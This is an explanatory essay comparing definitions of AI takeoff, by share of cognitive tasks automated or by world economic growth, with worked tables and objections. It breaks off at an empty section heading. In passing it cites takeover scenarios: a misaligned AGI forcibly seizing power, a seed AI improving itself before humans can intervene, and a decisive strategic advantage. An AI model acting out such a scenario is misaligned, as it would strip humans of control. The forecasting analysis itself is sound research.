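# Defining AI takeoff by cognitive tasks automated or by economic growth

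## What does AI takeoff mean, and why are there rival definitions?

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence that matters a good deal to AI that transforms the world. Forecasters mostly use the term when they argue about whether this transition will take days, years or decades. In a note on economic history for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo describes takeoff as AI going from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one", and adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

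The term "AI takeoff" is ambiguous because a takeoff is an interval, and its length depends on the starting point and endpoint chosen. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, asks roughly how much calendar time separates AI that could have a massive economic impact from AI that is completely transformative. He says he knows of no "very principled" way to choose either threshold. His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a month as an example of a fast takeoff and 50 years as an example of a slow one. But the same course of events can count as fast or slow depending on the thresholds. Suppose AI systems take ten years to climb from modest usefulness to human level, and then become far better than any human within six months. A forecaster who starts the clock at modest usefulness reports a takeoff of more than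 ten years, and one who starts it at human level reports six months, though they agree about every event and date.

Some authors also use "fast" and "slow" to describe more than duration. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes a long dispute between people who expect a breakthrough inside a small group (fast) and people who expect a continuous acceleration across a large firm or the broader economy (slow). They disagree about the shape of the process and where it happens, as well as how long it takes. A continuous process can still be over quickly. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of Davidson's study on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with Mount Everest, where each spot on the face is barely higher than the spot a millimetre away, but the face is still steep.

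### From human level to superintelligence

The older usage measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how fast superintelligence would follow once human-level AI existed. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) defines the term as a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". He wrote there that however long it takes to reach human level, the step beyond it is likely to be much quicker. In one scenario, a "seed AI" designs a smarter version of itself, which does the same in turn, with each cycle shorter than the last, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours.

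Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, supplied the scale that many people still have in mind. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on speed, gives its categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The book's argument for speed rests on a simple ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

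Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because its new abilities would attract money and attention. It would rise faster still after "crossover", the point past which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. If recalcitrance stays flat or falls meanwhile, each improvement speeds up the next. Grace laid the argument out as a chain of steps and did not think it held. She thought the most controversial step was the assumption that a high ratio of effort to recalcitrance before crossover either produces explosive growth by itself or means that crossover is close. Bostrom himself allowed that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded", as Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of his book.

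The argument concerns the interval from human-level AI to superintelligence. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, the reference entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, still describes takeoff in nearly the same way, as the transition from a threshold often called "human-level" to a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization.

Davidson's main interval runs from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and it ends about where Bostrom's begins. A cognitive task is any part of work that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does, so the thinking part of a physical job counts. The endpoint is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson uses to mean an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. This only roughly matches Bostrom's "human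 level", because Bostrom's seed AI is one machine mind, whereas Davidson's AGI could be many narrow systems working together. Since the two intervals cover largely different periods, a forecast for one is little guide to the other. Davidson's simulations give a median of about three years for his own interval. His best guess for Bostrom's is less than a year, mainly because AGI would multiply the research effort going into AI software more than tenfold. That would be a moderate or fast takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

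The starting point for measuring takeoff moved earlier because the disagreement shifted to what happens before human-level AI. In the older picture, which *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* attributes to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single program repeatedly rewrites its own source code and reaches superintelligence before humans can intervene. If not much happens before such a program exists, human level is the natural place to start counting. Christiano argued that a good deal would happen before then. A slightly worse AGI is easier to build, so somebody will build one first, and it would already transform the world. Davidson likewise thinks the bigger disagreement concerns the time between AI that is below human level but hugely consequential and AI at human level. In his forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he asks whether human-level AI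 will arrive suddenly or whether nearly as capable AI will exist many years earlier.

Other starting points are also in use. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the dates of several milestones, including the full automation of coding and superintelligence. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* refers to the speed of takeoff after AI has taken over AI research and development. A forecast of "a two-year takeoff" therefore means very little without a stated start and end point.

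### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

The choice of thresholds depends on what one wants to time. Davidson separates *capabilities takeoff*, how quickly AI's abilities improve as AI systems collectively approach and surpass human intelligence, from *impact takeoff*, how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one.

He measures AI's impact by gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, which he puts at roughly $100 trillion. He calls AI's economic impact significant when it adds about $5 trillion a year to that total. He calls it transformative when it brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, for instance by raising the growth rate of output about tenfold. Output has recently grown by about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in a little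 over 23 years. At ten times that rate, it would double in under three years.

AI's capabilities can take off faster than its impact, or more slowly. A fast capabilities takeoff could come with a slow impact takeoff if AI became able to do nearly everything within a year or two, but regulation, safety worries and other obstacles kept it out of most workplaces and gave way only over several decades. The reverse could happen if firms adopted each generation of AI with a shorter delay than the last. Impact would lag far behind capabilities at the start but catch up by the end, so it would arrive over a shorter period. In Davidson's extreme case, regulations prevent almost all economic effects from AI until a misaligned AGI, one with goals its makers did not intend, suddenly and forcibly takes power from humanity.

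He generally expects impact takeoff to be the slower of the two because human caution delays deployment, though AI well above human level might remove those delays. He also notes that mixing the two kinds of threshold might produce a negative duration. If takeoff is measured from AI that *actually* adds $10 trillion a year to the economy to AI that *could* kill everyone, the second might arrive before the first.

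Davidson thinks AI's impact is probably a more important question than its capability, and harder to forecast. A forecast of impact needs a forecast of capability, plus assumptions about scarce physical equipment, regulation and the tedious work of fitting AI into organisations. Those assumptions may also differ by domain. A shortage of equipment could greatly hold back technological progress without stopping whoever controls AGI from gaining a huge military advantage. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) also depends on separating capability from impact. It does not define AGI and superintelligence precisely, but it finds that under many assumptions the best course is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That advice makes sense only if AI can have a capability for a while without having its full effects.

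### Two families of definition

The task-share definition measures takeoff by the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, with each task weighted by what people earn from doing it. In Davidson's main version, takeoff runs from 20% to 100%. The percentage reflects capability, meaning what AI could take over given the computing power available to run it, whether or not any employer has handed over the work. It can therefore change before the economic statistics do, but nobody can simply look it up.

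The growth definition measures takeoff by how fast world output grows. Davidson's full report uses the time it takes for annual growth to rise from 5% to 20%. In Christiano's version, takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Both versions measure AI's impact. A considerable advantage of this definition is that economists already estimate world output, but AI affects output only after people put it to work, and only as far as other scarce inputs allow.

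The two definitions can give different answers for the same events. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, splits the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If AI's part starts small, it can grow rapidly for years with hardly any effect on total output, and then dominate it. According to the post, such a takeoff might be slow in technological progress and fast in GDP. In a made-up example, AI's part starts at 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output then grows by about 4% in the first year, 10% in the fourth and 24% in the sixth. Growth in total output rises from 5% to 20% in about four years, although AI's part grows at the same rate throughout.

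### Why the length of takeoff matters

Davidson worries that a faster takeoff would leave less time to respond to warning shots, which are clear evidence that AI is dangerous arriving before the point of no return. Fewer people would also be paying attention when that evidence came. He expects safety research to be especially productive on systems that resemble the dangerous ones in structure and behaviour but are not yet dangerous, and a fast takeoff would give researchers less time to study them.

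The other worry is that a fast takeoff could concentrate power. AI progress would have less time to spread around the world, so fewer actors would hold advanced systems, and one of them would be more likely to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this. In a reply quoted by Brundage, he argues that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks through many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no obvious way for one project to race ahead of the rest. The concern still shapes current proposals. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe his plan to replace the present race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to gain time for safety work and partly to keep unprecedented power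 out of a few hands.

A slower takeoff has a drawback, though. Davidson points out that, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a slow takeoff brings AGI *sooner*, because the weaker systems that come before it do more to speed up AI development. Takeoff speed is also far from settled among people who have thought about it for years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano, the leading defender of the gradual view, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

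These reasons do not all require measuring takeoff in the same way. The time available to study nearly dangerous systems depends on when AI capabilities reach that level, while public warning depends at least partly on effects that people outside the laboratories can see. If the task-share and growth definitions time the same event, a planner can use whichever is easier to measure. Otherwise, a government that waits for growth to reach 5% could find that most of the capabilities takeoff has already happened. One plausible view is that the two kinds of definition differ only over the starting point and share an endpoint, a world in which AI can do all cognitive work and output grows at an unprecedented rate. This view requires that full automation of cognitive work bring explosive growth reasonably soon, and that a 20% task share correspond to some growth rate other than 5%.

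## What does it mean for AI to automate 20% or 100% of cognitive tasks?

The percentages in the task-share definition are shares of pay. Davidson counts AI as able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks if it could take over the tasks that accounted for 20% of pay for cognitive work in 2020. "Readily" means that employers could profitably hand over the work within a year, and that there would be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. At 100%, AI could take over all the work that human brains do.

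### What counts as a cognitive task

Nearly all office work counts as cognitive, and so does the thinking in jobs that must be done in person. Davidson gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second. The plumber's purely physical labour does not count as cognitive.

He gives more examples in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Driving counts as cognitive, even though drivers turn a wheel and press pedals, because connecting a computer to the controls is trivial and the hard part is deciding what the car should do. Carrying boxes out of a house does not count, but planning the order in which to carry them does, as does instructing the person or robot that carries them. AI could therefore automate 100% of cognitive tasks while people still lay pipes and lift furniture,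 perhaps with an AI telling them how.

Tasks also vary in size. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives proofreading a document, checking a mathematical proof and giving medical advice as examples of coarse tasks, each made up of subtasks that may have subtasks of their own. Davidson wants to count only the smallest subtasks, so that he doesn't have to decide how much credit to give an AI that can suggest a diagnosis but cannot question the patient. However, it isn't obvious where the subdividing should stop.

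### Weighting tasks by pay

If every task counted equally, driving would matter no more than writing poems. Davidson therefore weights each task by the total amount that people earned while doing it in 2020. For one person, that amount is the time spent on the task multiplied by hourly pay. The weight of a task *T* is then

$$w_T = \frac{\sum_i \text{pay that person } i \text{ earns while doing } T}{\sum_i \text{all pay that person } i \text{ earns}}$$

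A hypothetical economy has three workers and four cognitive tasks. A driver earns $20 an hour and drives 40 hours a week. A clerk earns $25 an hour and spends 8 hours a week on emails and 24 on bookkeeping. An engineer earns $100 an hour and spends 4 hours a week on emails and 20 designing machines. Together they earn $4,000 a week.

| Task | Hours | Pay | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 40 | $800 | 20% |
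| Emails | 12 | $600 ($200 clerk, $400 engineer) | 15% |
| Bookkeeping | 24 | $600 | 15% |
| Designing machines | 20 | $2,000 | 50% |

AI that could do the driving would put this economy exactly at Davidson's starting point. AI that could do everything except design would cover three of the four tasks and 79% of the hours, but only 50% of the weight. The engineer's four hours of email count for twice as much as the clerk's eight. Weighting by pay therefore makes the measure depend more on what well-paid people do and, across the world, on work in rich countries.

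Davidson borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which AI is a tide rising over a landscape of human abilities. In Davidson's version, each task takes up an area of land proportional to its economic value in 2020, so at 20% automation a fifth of the land is under water.

Davidson keeps the weights fixed because automation makes a task cheap, and a cheap task takes up a smaller part of the economy. Suppose AI takes over the driving in the invented economy and spending on it falls from $800 to $80. With up-to-date weights, driving would now make up about 2% of spending on these tasks, and AI would seem to have automated almost nothing. Davidson compares this to farming, which occupied nearly everyone in 1500 but now accounts for less than 5% of the economy, because people became so good at producing food with little labour. He warns that someone using current weights could conclude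 that AI was never doing anything when it had already done almost everything. He describes 2020 as an arbitrary choice of year that makes the definition unambiguous. A set of slides on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, uses 2022.

### What "readily perform" requires

Davidson compares AI with a human professional, and the reliability it needs varies by task. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that driving software that is 99% reliable is worthless because crashes are so bad. An AI that drafts emails or code can make more mistakes and still be useful, since someone can check the draft before using it.

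The word "readily" adds two conditions. It would have to be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that the AI could do the task. They would also have to be able to finish the work within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they have started.

The time limit excludes much of what people ordinarily call automation. Davidson describes how offices moved from paper records to fairly simple computers, which were sufficient because organisations spent decades getting rid of paper, training their staff and persuading customers to fill in online forms. Computers eventually took over much of the work of filing clerks, but early computers could not readily do that work by the one-year test.

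Some of the speed of takeoff on this measure comes from the one-year rule. Davidson says the parts of his job are so interconnected that he could not separate out 20% of it for an AI to do. A system that could take on a fifth of his work within a year, without a long reorganisation first, would have to understand nearly all of it, and so "could be pretty close to just being able to do all of it". The slides likewise list the difficulty of automating just 20% of a job as a reason to think that AI at 100% is not much harder to build than AI at 20%. Davidson accepts that fixing the adaptation time narrows this gap in difficulty. If the definition allowed ten years of reorganisation, simpler systems would qualify and AI would reach 20% earlier. The date for 100% would probably move less, since very capable systems should need less reorganisation around them.

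### From "perform" to "automate"

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes between performing a task and automating it. AI can readily *automate* a task if it can readily perform it and there is enough runtime compute (the computing power available for running trained systems) to replace every human worker at that task. Davidson gives the example of an AI that can readily perform half of all cognitive tasks, but with only enough compute to run one copy. It would automate practically none of those tasks, because one copy cannot replace all the people who do them.

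To replace workers, AI has to match their output. If people worldwide write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion similarly useful ones. Automation also raises the output AI has to match in the remaining tasks. People who no longer write emails might code instead, and replacing the world's coders would then take more AI than before. In Davidson's model, a task counts as automated once AI does enough of it that all the human workers would do better to move to tasks AI has not yet taken over. He acknowledges that his figures therefore depend on the model. Different assumptions about where displaced workers go would give somewhat different dates for the same AI systems.

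The two endpoints also differ slightly. AGI requires only that one copy could run, while 100% automation requires enough copies to replace everyone who does cognitive work. This distinction usually changes Davidson's results by less than a year, because runtime compute rarely limits automation. Training a system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so anyone who can train one can generally run a great many copies. But if AGI turns out to need little computing power to train, it could arrive before there is enough computing power to replace the human workforce.

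### Why takeoff starts at 20% and ends at 100%

Davidson calls the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thinks 5% would be too low because a few one-off successes, such as automated driving, could account for it. He thinks 50% would be too high because AI may already be transforming the world by then.

His driving example supports the first point. In the interview, he supposes that the world's drivers earn $2 trillion a year and says that automating all driving would therefore automate 2% of economic tasks. He gets 2% by dividing by world output, but his formula divides by total pay, which is about half as large. Driving then comes to 4%, close to a 5% threshold. The slip matters more at higher thresholds. A 20% threshold means $20 trillion of pay, or two-fifths of everything people earn from work, if measured against world output, but $10 trillion if measured against total pay.

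Still, his reasons would support 15% or 30% equally well. The slides respond to the objection that 20% is arbitrary by dropping the starting point and showing how fast several quantities are growing a given number of years before AI can readily automate everything. In the median simulation, world output doubles every 21 years when full automation is ten years off, every 8.4 years when it is five years off, and every 0.7 years when it is one year off. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI. This approach avoids the arbitrary 20% but doesn't give a single figure for the length of takeoff.

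The effect of automating 20% of cognitive tasks also depends on which tasks they are. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Davidson imagines that the first 20% includes all the tasks of AI research and development. Hundreds of millions of AI workers could then be improving AI, and unless people deliberately slowed down, he would expect training runs to use 100 times as much effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a few months. If the first 20% were mostly driving and journalism, AI would not improve this way. He thinks AI developers will probably automate their own work early, and that AI might be able to do 40% or 50% of the tasks in AI research by the time it can do 20% in the wider economy. He therefore also reports takeoff for software and hardware research separately, with the same thresholds.

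The endpoint is less arbitrary, because at 100% AI could collectively replace all human cognitive output. Ajeya Cotra's earlier report, on which Davidson builds, forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that raises economic growth about tenfold. Davidson treats full automation as a more demanding threshold and assumes that AGI takes ten times as much effective compute to train as transformative AI.

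Some of the things people fear or hope for may happen between the two thresholds. In his strongest case for a fast takeoff, Davidson argues that AI that could give clear warning of danger probably comes after the 20% mark, and that AI that could kill everyone if misaligned probably comes before the 100% mark. The time available to act on a warning would then be shorter than the time between the two marks, even if the forecasts of both dates were correct.

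### The $10 trillion estimate

Davidson translates the starting point into money. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to workers as pay. A fifth of that pay is

$$\$100\text{ trillion} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 = \$10\text{ trillion a year}$$

The calculation uses pay as a rough measure of the value of work. If AI does a fifth of the work and the people who used to do it move to other work of similar value, output rises by roughly what they were earning. By the same calculation, automating 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. Davidson calls AI's economic impact significant at $5 trillion a year, which corresponds to automating about 10% of cognitive tasks.

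In the footnotes to the version of the study on Open Philanthropy's website, he explains why the estimate could be too high or too low. It may be a bit high because many tasks include some physical labour that AI would not do. But AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced, since it would be cheaper to run, and it would also speed up technological progress and the accumulation of capital. He does not calculate the net effect. A proper estimate would also have to account for how much the tasks AI cannot do limit total output.

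The $10 trillion is potential output, the amount AI would add if organisations deployed it wherever they could do so profitably after no more than a year's adaptation. AI could pass the 20% mark while actually adding far less. Even if it added the full amount, economists expect the share of spending on the automated tasks to fall, as those tasks get cheaper and spending shifts to whatever remains expensive (the Baumol effect). Davidson notes that total output would still be higher by the full $10 trillion.

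### Objections to counting tasks

The most practical objection is that nobody knows how to measure the share. Benchmarks test particular systems on narrow tasks, and *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that there is no straightforward way to measure what all AI systems together can do across all cognitive work. Davidson's own estimates show how uncertain the share is. In his 2023 study, he infers from market size that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks, since valuations of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion and 1% would represent $500 billion a year. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which he gave after trying out GPT-4, he found it plausible that with some work on applying the model "you could get to 10% today, or within a year".

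These figures differ by a factor of at least ten, and neither method is satisfactory. The first infers what AI could do from what people pay for it, so it reflects the adoption delays that the definition excludes. The second relies on one person's impression of a chatbot. Davidson admits that such measures risk being "made-up concepts" that come from a growth model and lack a firm grounding in reality. He keeps them partly because they fit well into economic models of automation.

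Another problem is that people's tasks change after 2020, and AI will help create new ones. Suppose AI takes over all four tasks in the invented economy and people find paid work checking what it does. By 2020 weights, AI has automated 100% of cognitive tasks, although people are still paid to think. Davidson acknowledges that there is no fixed set of tasks, but essentially replies that a fixed list keeps the definition unambiguous. That seems a reasonable trade near 100%, because AI that could do every cognitive task of 2020, including science and engineering, could probably learn most new ones too. The objection is stronger near 20%. AI at that level might be good at established tasks and poor at new ones, and the 2020 percentage would then overstate how much of the current economy it could take over.

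The share of tasks AI can perform also doesn't reflect what the AI costs to run. Davidson replies that running it will be cheap. When he wrote, renting an A100, a chip commonly used for AI, cost about $1 an hour. The chip performs about 10^14 operations a second, and a standard estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so ten chips, at $10 an hour, would match a brain. He expects prices to keep falling, but adds that heavy demand for chips could push them back up and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. In that case, he says, tracking when automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful.

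The $10 figure is weak support. It depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that Davidson himself doubts is fully meaningful, and an AI might not need about as much computation as a brain does. Ten dollars an hour is also low compared with an engineer's pay but high compared with wages in many poorer countries. However, the objection applies less to the definition than his wording implies, because the definition, read strictly, already accounts for the running cost. If AI cost more than the person it replaced, adapting a workflow to it would not be profitable, so the AI could not "readily" perform the task.

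Adding up tasks also assumes that they are independent. Whether AI can do one task may depend on whether it already does related tasks. An AI that does all of a firm's bookkeeping can answer emails about late invoices more easily than one that has never seen the accounts. Davidson lists this assumption among the weaknesses of the approach and says he does not model the dependence between tasks. Such dependence suggests that the share could rise in jumps, as clusters of connected tasks become automatable together.

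Finally, most jobs mix thinking with physical work, and the formula gives no way to separate them. A plumber tightening a joint is thinking and moving at once, and earns one wage for both. Suppose 30% of the world's pay is for physical labour. Pay for cognitive work is then $35 trillion, and 20% of that is $7 trillion rather than $10 trillion. Because the formula divides by all pay, AI that could do every cognitive task would also score only 70%, unless we first removed pay for physical work from the total. Davidson's remarks that $10 trillion is a bit high, and that cheaper AI makes up for it, are about the dollar figure and leave open how to divide pay between cognitive and physical work. Forecasters who divide it differently will get different dates for when AI reaches 20%.

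### Shares of jobs and technical exposure

People often restate the definition in terms of jobs. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, for example, describes the interval as running from AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do 100%. Apart from physical work, this makes little difference at 100%, but it can make a large difference at 20%. In the invented economy, AI that can only write emails has automated 15% of tasks but no jobs, because the clerk still keeps the books and the engineer still designs machines. Similarly, a study by Brynjolfsson (2018), quoted in the footnotes on Open Philanthropy's site, found that most real occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning, but few are suited to full automation. AI would therefore usually reach 20% of tasks well before it could replace the people in 20% of jobs, and a takeoff measured in whole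 jobs would start later and look shorter.

More recent work also measures shares of tasks without Davidson's thresholds. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) estimates the wage value of the skills that AI systems can technically perform in each occupation. It scores each occupation from 0 to 100%, based on how important, automatable and widespread each skill is, and the scores can be combined for industries and regions. Like Davidson's measure, it weights work by pay and is meant to measure what AI can do before employers adopt it.

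*The Iceberg Index* uses a different test, though. It counts a skill as automatable if tools exist that language models can use to perform the relevant tasks, even if adopting them would be unprofitable or take a year or more, and even if there isn't enough computing power to replace everyone. This makes the test looser than "readily automate", but it is stricter in one respect. The tools must already exist, whereas Davidson would count a task if a firm could build the tools in six months. A score of 20% on the index therefore does not mean that AI has reached his starting point. The index also has no starting point or endpoint of its own, because it is meant to show which workers are exposed to AI at a given time.

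One milestone in the AI Futures Project's model is the full automation of coding. This is a 100% threshold for one kind of work, and AI could reach it while automating far less than 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by pay.

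## How is takeoff defined by economic growth, and what are the objections?

The best-known growth definition is the test Christiano proposed in 2018. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which output doubles, and fast otherwise. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

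The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles nearly always falls within a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

Christiano thinks faster economic growth would be a good guide to the other consequences of incredibly powerful AI, including large military advantages. He predicts slow takeoff because he expects merely very powerful AI to come first. That earlier AI would not make output grow by 100% a year, but it might make it grow by 50%. He thinks incredibly powerful AI is likely to follow years later, rather than months or decades. Two years of 50% growth would multiply output by 2.25, so even a two-year gap would satisfy his test for slow takeoff.

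He argues that if somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on an AI that merely transforms it. Organisations are slow to adopt today's AI but would quickly adopt very powerful AI, so he expects them to adopt the systems in between at an intermediate speed. His whole argument depends on those systems reaching the wider economy before better ones replace them.

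### Growth rates and doubling times

In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson instead defines takeoff as the rise in annual economic growth from 5% to 20%. The summary on Open Philanthropy's website also starts at 5% but suggests 30% as the endpoint. Davidson picks 5% because it is well above the recent rate of 3%. In the data he used, annual growth last exceeded 5% in 2006, and the five-year average last did so in 1974. He excludes rebounds from wars or disasters because he wants growth that comes mainly from new technology. He picks 20% because he expects people to be struggling to keep up with events by then.

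Cotra also uses growth to define transformative AI, as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere that doing so was profitable. Kokotajlo quotes this definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. It measures the growth AI could cause, so software could qualify while actual growth stayed at 3%. It also describes only one threshold, and a takeoff needs two.

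Converting growth rates into doubling times makes these definitions easier to compare. At a steady growth rate *g*, output doubles in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years}$$

| Annual growth | Years to double | Use in the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | Recent growth |
| 5% | 14.2 | Davidson's starting point |
| 9% | 8 | Christiano's eight-year doubling |
| 19% | 4 | Christiano's four-year doubling |
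| 20% | 3.8 | Davidson's endpoint in the full report |
| 30% | 2.6 | Davidson's endpoint in the summary; ten times recent growth |
| 41% | 2 | Christiano's two-year doubling |
| 100% | 1 | Christiano's one-year doubling |

Davidson's 20% endpoint is almost the same pace as Christiano's four-year doubling. Davidson therefore stops the clock at about the speed where Christiano's test starts to matter, and the two can disagree completely about the same economy. Here are three invented growth paths:

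| Path | Growth in successive years | Time from 5% to 20% | Total growth in the four years before output first doubles in a year | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long climb, then a jump | 5, 6, 8, 10, 13, 16, 20, 100% | 6 years | 73% | Fast |
| Early jump, then a climb | 3, 5, 20, 22, 25, 30, 100% | 1 year | 138% | Slow |
| Levelling off | 3, 5, 10, 20%, then 25% every year | 2 years | Output never doubles in a year | No verdict |

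The long climb takes six years on Davidson's measure, but it fails Christiano's test for slow takeoff because output grows by only 73% in the four years before the jump. The early jump takes one year on Davidson's measure and passes Christiano's test easily. Small differences in growth can also change the result. If output grows by 5%, 10%, 25% and 40% in the four years before the year of 100% growth, it has just doubled and takeoff is slow. If the fourth year's growth is 35% instead of 40%, output has grown by 95% and takeoff is fast.

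### When growth never becomes very fast

Christiano's two categories don't cover the path that levels off. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a taxonomy by Matthew Barnett, adds a third category, "no takeoff", for the view that AI will never bring very fast growth. Barnett names the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable sceptic of AI takeoff. Growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet, which gives the view some historical support. The view is also compatible with people eventually building superintelligent machines.

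Barnett describes "no takeoff" in two ways that don't quite match. He first uses it for the belief that output will never double in a single year, and then suggests a ceiling of perhaps 30% growth in any one year. An economy whose growth peaked at 60% a year would fit the first description but not the second. An economy that settled at 25% growth would fit both, although it would have completed a takeoff in two years on Davidson's interval from 5% to 20%, and would never complete one with Davidson's 30% endpoint.

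The taxonomy also covers other economic views. Hanson argues that machine intelligence could make output double within months. A doubling every six months is growth of 300% a year, far above any threshold in the table. Tobias Baumann proposes measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity grows. He allows for measuring this in "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of growth. One year of 100% growth and four years of 19% annual growth each contain one doubling, so they could count as equally long in economic time.

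### Ratios between doubling times

A third measure is the ratio of each doubling time to the next. Davidson prefers it in one respect, because it needs no arbitrary starting point or endpoint. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that the ratios would be about 2. Davidson's best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. He gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8, and also found it plausible that every ratio would stay below 2. His scheme has no label for a ratio of 3, which is awkward because his own best guess includes it. He also concedes that ratios are harder to think about than years.

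The cut-off at 4 is connected to Christiano's test if growth accelerates smoothly, with every doubling shorter than the last by the same ratio *r*. The doubling just before the first one-year doubling then took *r* years, so if *r* is 4 or less, output had already doubled within four years. A ratio of 4 implies about seven and a half years between 5% and 20% growth, and a ratio of 2 implies about fifteen. A takeoff right at Christiano's boundary would therefore seem fairly slow on Davidson's interval, but it would then need only about two more years to go from 20% to 100%.

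No economy could keep this up indefinitely. With a ratio of 2, a 24-year doubling leads to doublings of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 years, and the whole infinite series after the first adds up to only 24 years. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. Roodman, whose estimates of past output Davidson uses, built a model of it in which the median date for infinite output is 2047. That date is a sign that the model must fail somewhere, but parts of the historical record do look roughly hyperbolic. Davidson calculated the doubling times and ratios below from Roodman's data, and the growth rates follow from the doubling times:

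| Period ending | Doubling time (years) | Equivalent annual growth | Ratio to the previous doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 BC | 1,293 | 0.05% | |
| 2000 BC | 1,014 | 0.07% | 1.3 |
| 1000 BC | 1,081 | 0.06% | 0.9 |
| 500 BC | 480 | 0.14% | 2.3 |
| 200 BC | 493 | 0.14% | 1.0 |
| AD 1100 | 1,055 | 0.07% | 0.5 |
| 1500 | 539 | 0.13% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 223 | 0.31% | 2.4 |
| 1870 | 83 | 0.84% | 2.7 |
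| 1913 | 33 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 31 | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.2 |

The four ratios between 1100 and 1913 are between 2 and 3, and the five since then are below 2. The ratio stayed below 4 even during the Industrial Revolution, so a takeoff that Davidson would call fast would be more abrupt than anything in the table. But the early figures are rough, and because they are centuries apart, they would not show a short burst of growth.

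AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies a general form of Christiano's test to another set of historical estimates that goes further back. Kokotajlo, its corresponding author, looked for times when output doubled over some period before it had ever doubled over one four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years before that, around the start of farming, and had apparently never before doubled in as few as 24,000 years.

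The evidence for the older case is thin. Near the end of the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. Doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken 45,000 years at a constant pace. The three centuries after 1300 are almost another case, but output had already doubled once within the 1,200 years before 1200. Fast takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore has two precedents, both in or near prehistory, when output was tiny and the estimates are least reliable.

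### Gradual AI progress can still fail the test

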